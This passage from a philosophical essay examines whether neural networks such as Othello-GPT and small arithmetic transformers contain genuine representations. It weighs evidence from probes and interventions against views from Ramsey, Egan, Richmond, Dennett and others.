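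Local rules can also be hard to tell apart from a general method. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that several language models arrange numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the clock method. The last digit of a number is its position on a circle with ten places, so a unit that responds to answers ending in 6 could be applying a local rule or carrying out part of the clock method.

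The rules a network follows narrow what we can say it represents. In 2019, Tom McCoy and others found that BERT tended to classify one sentence as following from another whenever all its words appeared in the other. By this rule, "the lawyer saw the doctor" follows from "the doctor saw the lawyer". Yetman points out that BERT still does well on common test sets where the rule works, so whether its behaviour counts as robust depends on the range of cases we want to explain. If BERT has a state that tracks shared words, the natural conclusion is that it represents shared words rather than logical consequence.

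### Missing, partial or unused

A failed test can mean that a network has no representation of something, has a partial or coarse one, or has a good one that it didn't use. The Othello results of Vafa and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell which. They took a transformer that already played Othello and retrained it on tiny data sets that gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. When different orders of moves led to the same board, its predictions were no more consistent than those of a network with no Othello training (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). It was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84).

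The transformer most often mixed up boards that allowed the same next moves, so Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. Such a partial representation would make sense for a network that only has to continue a game.

Another of their experiments fits better with the network having a good representation that retraining on the small data sets failed to use. They retrained the same kind of transformer on full game records to answer questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. It answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time if it had earlier been trained on Othello, and 75.4% if it had not. For whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. A network that had learned only which moves are legal would be unlikely to gain so much. Lampinen and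 colleagues found that easy features can dominate a network's activations even when it computes harder ones equally well, so a network retrained on 100 examples may rely on the easiest feature available.

The shortest-path taxi model is probably a mixed case. A probe could read its current intersection 91% of the time, so the model had information about its location. But it had practised only efficient routes, and it failed as soon as it had to recover from a wrong turn. The experiments so far can't show whether its map was too patchy to plan a new route or whether it had never learned to plan from its current location. To find out, researchers would have to edit the model's representation of its location during a detour and see whether it continued correctly from the new location. The street-route transformer in *World Modeling in Transformers* did use an internal map, so poor scores on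 behavioural tests don't show that such networks lack one.

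## Whether the representations are in the network or in our description of it

When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal states, it predicted moves that fitted the edited board. Someone could accept every measurement in that experiment and still deny that the states represent a board. On this view, some numbers depend on the moves so far and affect the next prediction, and "board" is only our name for them. More experiments of the same kind won't settle this disagreement, because the two sides already agree about what the network will do.

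### What a representation does that a mere cause doesn't

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey set what he called the job description challenge. Anyone who says that an internal state is a representation has to describe the job it does as a representation, beyond its job as a cause. A gun's firing pin fails this challenge. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, which sets off the cartridge, so the pin carries information about the trigger and the gun depends on it to fire. But nobody explains guns by saying that the pin represents the trigger, because that would add nothing to the explanation that the trigger releases the pin and the pin strikes the cartridge.

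Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations are like firing pins, which are just reliable links in a causal chain. He includes brain cells that simply respond to some feature and much of what researchers had described in neural networks. If "representation" covers any such link, then saying that minds work by representing things means little more than that they have working parts, so he calls such a theory vacuous. He makes an exception for maps and models, which have a recognisable job, since a system can use them as substitutes for what they represent.

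The sameness network is a weak answer to this challenge, because units h₃ and h₄ respond to a difference between the faces and help to cause the answer, which is roughly what a firing pin does. Othello-GPT is a better one. If we know only that researchers have moved its activations in a certain direction, we have to run the network to find out what it will do. But if we also know that the direction stands for a black disc on E6, we can use the rules of Othello to work out the new legal moves in advance. The effect of the edit depends on what is on the other squares, as it would if the network were using a substitute for the board. Saying that the firing pin represents the trigger does not give us similar help in predicting what the gun will do.

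Ramsey's challenge therefore doesn't show that "representation" is an empty word for networks. But a successful probe or a single ablation isn't enough to answer the challenge, because a gun's firing pin would pass both tests.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, the leading deflationist, thinks talk of content is useful to scientists but isn't part of their theories. As Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Egan holds that the theory proper describes brain activity without mentioning representation. On her view, content is a gloss on this description that helps scientists communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability they wanted to explain.

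Moving part of a network to new surroundings shows why this view is appealing. Suppose an engineer removes the part of the sameness network that computes h₃ and h₄ and connects x₃ and x₄ to two switches on a staircase, so that a lamp comes on when the switches are in different positions. The weights are the same, and h₃ + h₄ still equals |x₃ − x₄|, but nobody would say that these units now represent facial expressions. Only the gloss has changed, since the mathematical description applies in both places.

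A realist can reply that some facts about a thing depend on its surroundings. A key stops being the key to a house when the owner changes the lock, although the metal is the same. Being the key to that house is still a fact about the key and the lock, whatever anyone says about them. Content could be like this. To explain why the network is right about faces, we need both the formula |x₃ − x₄| and the fact that x₃ is 1 when the first face smiles. Egan's explanations include facts of this second kind, so a realist may say that she has described what content consists of without calling it content.

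Critics including Ramsey and Karen Neander present this point as a dilemma, which Richmond summarises. If being a representation is trivial, deflationists agree with those who want to eliminate representations. If it is substantial and depends on context, a realist can include the context in the definition. The second possibility seems worse for deflationists because it makes their view hard to distinguish from modest realism.

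### What the word helps scientists do

On Rosa Cao's pragmatist view, as Richmond reports it, whether some activity counts as a representation depends partly on how scientists use it in an explanation. Richmond goes further and argues that we can understand such explanations without knowing what a representation is. Philosophers usually try to define a special property that they assume these explanations attribute to parts of the brain. Richmond rejects that assumption because a concept can help science in other ways.

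On this account, the word "represents" lets scientists borrow structure from one subject to model another. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, contains a pin and slot that researchers describe as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description lets them use astronomy as a model of the gears. They know which movements of the device should correspond to which movements in the sky, so they can tell whether the model is accurate. None of this depends on whether the device "really" represents the moon. Richmond thinks neuroscientists use the environment to model the brain in the same way.

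Research on Othello-GPT fits this account well. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board state from the network's activations once they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Relabelling the discs helped them describe the network better, and they didn't need to define representation first.

Richmond also has an account of error. Mineralogists describe an ideal crystal and call real crystals imperfect where they differ from it. When neuroscientists say that the brain's face area misrepresented a house as a face, they are likewise marking a case that their model can leave out. They can include the case if the error is informative, as when people regularly see faces in electrical outlets.

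Disputes about what neural activity represents become disputes about which model is best. For example, activity in the hippocampus correlates with both an animal's location and the direction it is about to turn. The correlation with turning exists only because animals tend to move to one side before they turn. Location therefore gives the better model, and scientists can reasonably say that the activity represents location.

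Richmond considers this a form of realism, because it accepts that the brain states exist and that the explanations can be true. An ecologist can correctly say that a river has fewer fish because there are fewer trees nearby, even if biologists can't say what all fish or all trees have in common.

Richmond argues that a brain area can't represent something just because that thing is a good model of the area, since a navigation program might model a mouse's hippocampus as well as the mouse's surroundings do. But the program and the surroundings differ in a way that doesn't depend on the scientist. If someone moves a wall, the mouse may take a wrong turn, while changing the program doesn't affect the mouse. Realists can say that the hippocampus represents the surroundings partly because the mouse's success depends on them. Richmond could accept that dependence and still doubt that saying the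 hippocampus represents the surroundings adds anything, but the disagreement would then be quite small.

### Could all such claims be false?

A harsher view, the error theory that Harding describes, is that claims about representations in networks are false. Its best support is that, although we may be missing something about how the brain works, we know every step of the sameness network's computation and can describe it all without mentioning faces. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues adds to the doubt, because unrestricted alignment maps would let us match a network to many incompatible algorithms.

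But a complete low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false. A pocket calculator adds, even though we could record all its voltages without mentioning addition. Similarly, if we describe the sameness network as comparing the shapes, then the faces, and then the results of those two comparisons, we correctly predict the outcomes of all 256 swaps between inputs. An error theorist could accept this algorithm and deny only that its variables stand for anything, but that is close to Egan's position. A stricter error theorist has to explain why a false account of Othello-GPT's board leads to so many correct predictions.

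### Seeing representations in the laboratory

*Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) argues that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. On this view, philosophers are mistaken to treat representations as theoretical entities and ask whether we have enough reason to believe in them.

Part of their discussion concerns working memory and uses the data-processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, then Y carries at least as much information about X as Z does:

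I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z)

Suppose a light flashes in one of eight places, each equally likely. A monkey waits until the light has gone and then looks at the right place every time. Its eye movement carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about where the light was, so some state inside the monkey must have carried at least 3 bits between the flash and the eye movement. Neuroscientists can look for that state, record it and disrupt it.

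The inequality guarantees only that something carries the information. Every layer of a feedforward network does that, even if the weights are random. We need a further standard to decide whether the state is also a representation, and critics object at this step.

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, uses a standard for map-like representations that comes from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. It has four conditions:

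- **Similarity**: parts of the vehicle match parts of the target one to one, and a relation among the first mirrors a relation among the second.
- **Guidance**: this similarity guides what the system does about the target.
- **Decoupling**: the guidance can continue when the system is out of contact with the target.
- **Error detection**: the system can detect errors that the vehicle produces.

Facchin considers single neurons, maps made of many neurons, and activation spaces, and argues that none of them meets the standard. Facchin also notes that a representation is a relation between a vehicle and its target, so someone looking only at the brain could observe at most the vehicle.

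The circles in the transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 meet the first two of these conditions, because they mirror the arithmetic and the answers depend on them. But a network with fixed weights usually can't detect that its answer was wrong. The loss function measures errors during training, but it isn't part of the network. If error detection is essential, few of the networks researchers have studied contain map-like representations. That condition seems too strict, though, because a tourist can follow a map without being able to discover that it's wrong.

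Observation can't settle the dispute by itself. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can print every activation, yet people who have read the same numbers still disagree. Richmond explains why in a reply to Thomson and Piccinini. If you stub your toe on a tree, you have good evidence that the tree exists, but you haven't learned whether all trees share some property that makes them trees. Similarly, manipulating a brain state confirms that the state exists. The Othello edits go further because they also show that the manipulated state's effects fit a particular board.

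### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam defended realism about science as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, it would be astonishing that theories about electrons worked so well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require mechanistic explanations to be "ontic", meaning that the things an explanation mentions are real, but concede that there may be no direct test of whether a feature inside a network is real. They therefore treat the success of explanations based on features as evidence that the features are real, since this success would be a miracle if nothing in the network corresponded to them.

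To illustrate an explanation that isn't ontic, they imagine someone saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The aether is an awkward example for them because a theory that relied on it made a successful prediction. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a theory of light as waves in an aether to a competition of the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson showed that the theory predicted a bright spot in the centre of a round object's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Physicists have since given up the aether. In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed many other theories that had been successful but false, including the theory that heat is a fluid, and argued that success is poor evidence that a theory's entities exist.

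In a small example from interpretability, Li, Hopkins and colleagues' explanation of Othello-GPT led to very successful edits, even though it wrongly described the format of the representations as non-linear.

The explanation of Othello-GPT was right, however, that the network keeps track of the board, and its predictions relied on that claim. Realists about physics give a similar answer to Laudan. Fresnel's mathematics of waves predicted the bright spot, and much of that mathematics survived after physicists abandoned the aether. The no-miracles argument therefore supports the parts of an explanation that its successes depend on. For Othello-GPT, it supports the claim about what the network's state represents more than the details of how the network encodes it.

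The argument also needs successes that would be surprising if the explanation were false. The perfect matches between an algorithm and untrained language models were unsurprising, because the alignment maps were flexible enough to produce them. Selection can also make success unsurprising. Bas van Fraassen answered Putnam that scientists keep successful theories because they discard the ones that fail. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, published examples from the minority of prompts on which their method worked well. But selection explains only why an account fits the tests it has already passed, not why the edits to Othello-GPT also worked on boards that no legal game could produce.

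### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns falls between full realism and the view that representations are useful fictions. Roughly, a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains some mistakes. Dennett's best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A five-cell shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but someone who knows about them can predict where one will be in a thousand steps without updating any cells.

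On this view, a claim about representation is better supported the more it simplifies our description of the network. A full list of the sameness network's answers takes only sixteen bits, so saying that it compares two comparisons simplifies almost nothing. If each of the four pictures could be any of 100, there would be 100 million possible inputs, and the same short sentence would give the right answer for all of them.

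Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply the idea to grammar in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentaries on an earlier article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In that article, they had argued that language models can teach linguists something about language. They hold that linguistic theory describes real patterns in both people and language models, even if no circuit in either implements the theory exactly.

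Two of the commentators, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, asked whether these patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suggested that Futrell and Mahowald had Dennett's idea slightly backwards, because complex patterns in the Game of Life come from simple rules, while a theory of grammar is a tidy description of a messy mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald replied that beliefs are a better comparison. You believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though you may never have thought about it, and probably nothing in your head consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing it to you still helps predict what you will say.

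This is a reasonable defence of grammar, but realists about internal states need more than a pattern in behaviour. The enormous table of an agent's actions, for example, contains a pattern of choices from which we could work out how often a door opens, but no entry represents that frequency. If a pattern in behaviour were enough, the table would count as representing the frequency just as much as an agent that stores it and calculates with it. Realists need a pattern in the internal states and their effects, which interventions can reveal. Nefdt and Ladyman's question about where the patterns are therefore matters a great deal for networks.

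Another commentator, Raphaël Millière, thinks interpretability can show in detail which algorithms language models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald are more doubtful that the answers will be clean, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists, but they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rough description may be enough to steer a model, while guaranteeing safety requires a more exact one. Our purposes help determine which description we should look for, but whether that description fits still depends on the network.

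### Satisfying several theories at once

Philosophers may not have to agree on a theory of representation if language models satisfy all the main ones. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* draws five conditions from rival theories and argues that language models meet each one.

| Condition | Source | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Informational theories | Probes on Othello-GPT |
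| States affect behaviour | Jerry Fodor | Edits to Othello-GPT's board |
| States support recognisable reasoning | Jerry Fodor | GPT-4's judgements about objects; addition on a circle |
| Relations among states mirror relations in the world | Structural theories | Colour words and directions |
| A selection process produced the states | Teleosemantics | Training to reduce a loss |

Some of this evidence concerns things a model can't observe directly. In 2024, Adam Shai and others trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would keep updating the probability of each hidden state. The transformers' activations contained these probabilities, arranged in the predicted geometry, even when it was a fractal. The activations also contained information about the future beyond the next symbol.

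The evidence about objects comes from Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a stick that someone uses to wipe a floor. When GPT-4 judged whether such an object was a mop, the object's structure and use mattered more than why someone had made it. People show a similar pattern. But the experiment tested GPT-4's answers, not its internal states.

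The table also combines evidence from different systems. Othello-GPT, GPT-4 and the network that adds on a circle each meet some of the conditions, but the same states have to meet all the conditions to satisfy the rival theories together. The adding network comes closest: its circles carry information about the numbers, its answers depend on the circles, its steps are valid trigonometry, the circles mirror the arithmetic, and training on correct sums produced them. This makes a good case that some network has representations, but the adding network is tiny and does only addition.

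Theories can also agree that a state is a representation but disagree about what it represents, as Millikan's and Neander's do about the frog's visual signal. So even if the argument shows that we can decide whether networks represent anything without agreeing on a theory, we would still need a theory to say what their states represent.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that existing theories of representation may not fully apply to current AI systems. Most of these theories require causal connections to the world and a process of natural selection. Networks learn mainly from human-made texts and photographs, so their states might represent only human representations of the world. It is also unclear whether training is the right kind of learning to replace natural selection. According to the abstract, philosophers could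 plausibly adapt the theories, but a completely new theory might leave interpretability researchers without a justification for borrowing the methods of cognitive science.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the worry about causes with the example of a barometer. A low reading represents a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes a model's states. The example shows that an indirect connection can be enough for representation. But a barometer reading represents air pressure more directly than it represents a storm, so the example leaves open whether a language model's states are about cats or about what people write about them.

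Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little, but they think language models meet them to a higher degree. This seems right, but a theory would also have to specify what degree is enough.

### Whole networks as scientific models

Scientists also use trained networks to study diseases, materials and the climate. They can ask whether the whole network represents its subject, as a set of equations can represent the weather. This question is separate from whether the network's internal states have content. A network that predicts orbits might represent the solar system for an astronomer even if none of its internal states represents gravity.

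Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that trained networks do represent their subjects, because scientists interpret the inputs and outputs as measurements of real things. But models differ in how much of their structure we can interpret in this way. In a linear regression, almost every variable corresponds to something that the scientist measured:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

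At the other extreme, physicists have modelled fluids as points on a two-dimensional grid that change in discrete steps. These models can reproduce large-scale flows, but a physicist who thought real fluids had this grid structure would be badly mistaken. Duede concludes that we have no good general reason to treat deep networks as more detailed than highly idealised models.

One of Duede's examples is a 2018 network that predicts the energy involved in forming chemical compounds. The researchers reported that its first layer grouped elements by their positions in the periodic table and that later layers represented interactions between elements. Duede objects that they assumed the layers had such contents. Transforming the previous layer isn't enough to give a layer these contents, since a photograph of a painting of an orchard depicts the painting, not the orchard.

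The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues shows why this caution is sensible, since it predicted positions very well but yielded no consistent law of gravity. Duede's argument about distributed networks, in which many units contribute to each content, is less convincing. Duede argues that retraining such a network could change what every unit contributes, so we have no reason to expect a unit to have a definite content. But the content might belong to a pattern across many units, as it does for the numbers on a circle. Interventions can also provide the independent evidence Duede asks for, though only for one network at a time.

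Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, agrees that networks are highly idealised but argues that they can still represent things. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, for example, counters on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board becomes segregated. No real city works like this, since moving costs money and institutions also discriminate. Sullivan uses James Nguyen's view that a model represents its subject if a suitable key translates facts about the model into true claims about the subject. The key for Schelling's model turns the result on the board into the claim that even weak preferences about neighbours' race make a city susceptible to segregation. On this view, a model doesn't have to resemble its subject. We can draw the same conclusions about Barack Obama from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary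 one, if we know how to read it.

Sullivan applies this to a 2017 network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. The network receives images resized to 299 × 299 pixels and encoded as numbers, so its input looks less like skin than the original photographs do. An interpretability method first identifies the features that mattered to the classification. A key then translates those features into a claim about moles, such as that certain differences in pigment can indicate melanoma. Without outside evidence linking the features to the disease, scientists learn only a possible explanation.

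The key needs limits for the same reason alignment maps do. With a complicated enough key, we could translate a photograph of anyone into truths about Obama, but the truths would come from the key. Schelling's model avoids this problem because its key is short and easy to state. The melanoma network's key depends on an interpretability method. If the method picks out features the network didn't use, the resulting claim about moles may be true, but the scientist hasn't learned it from the network.
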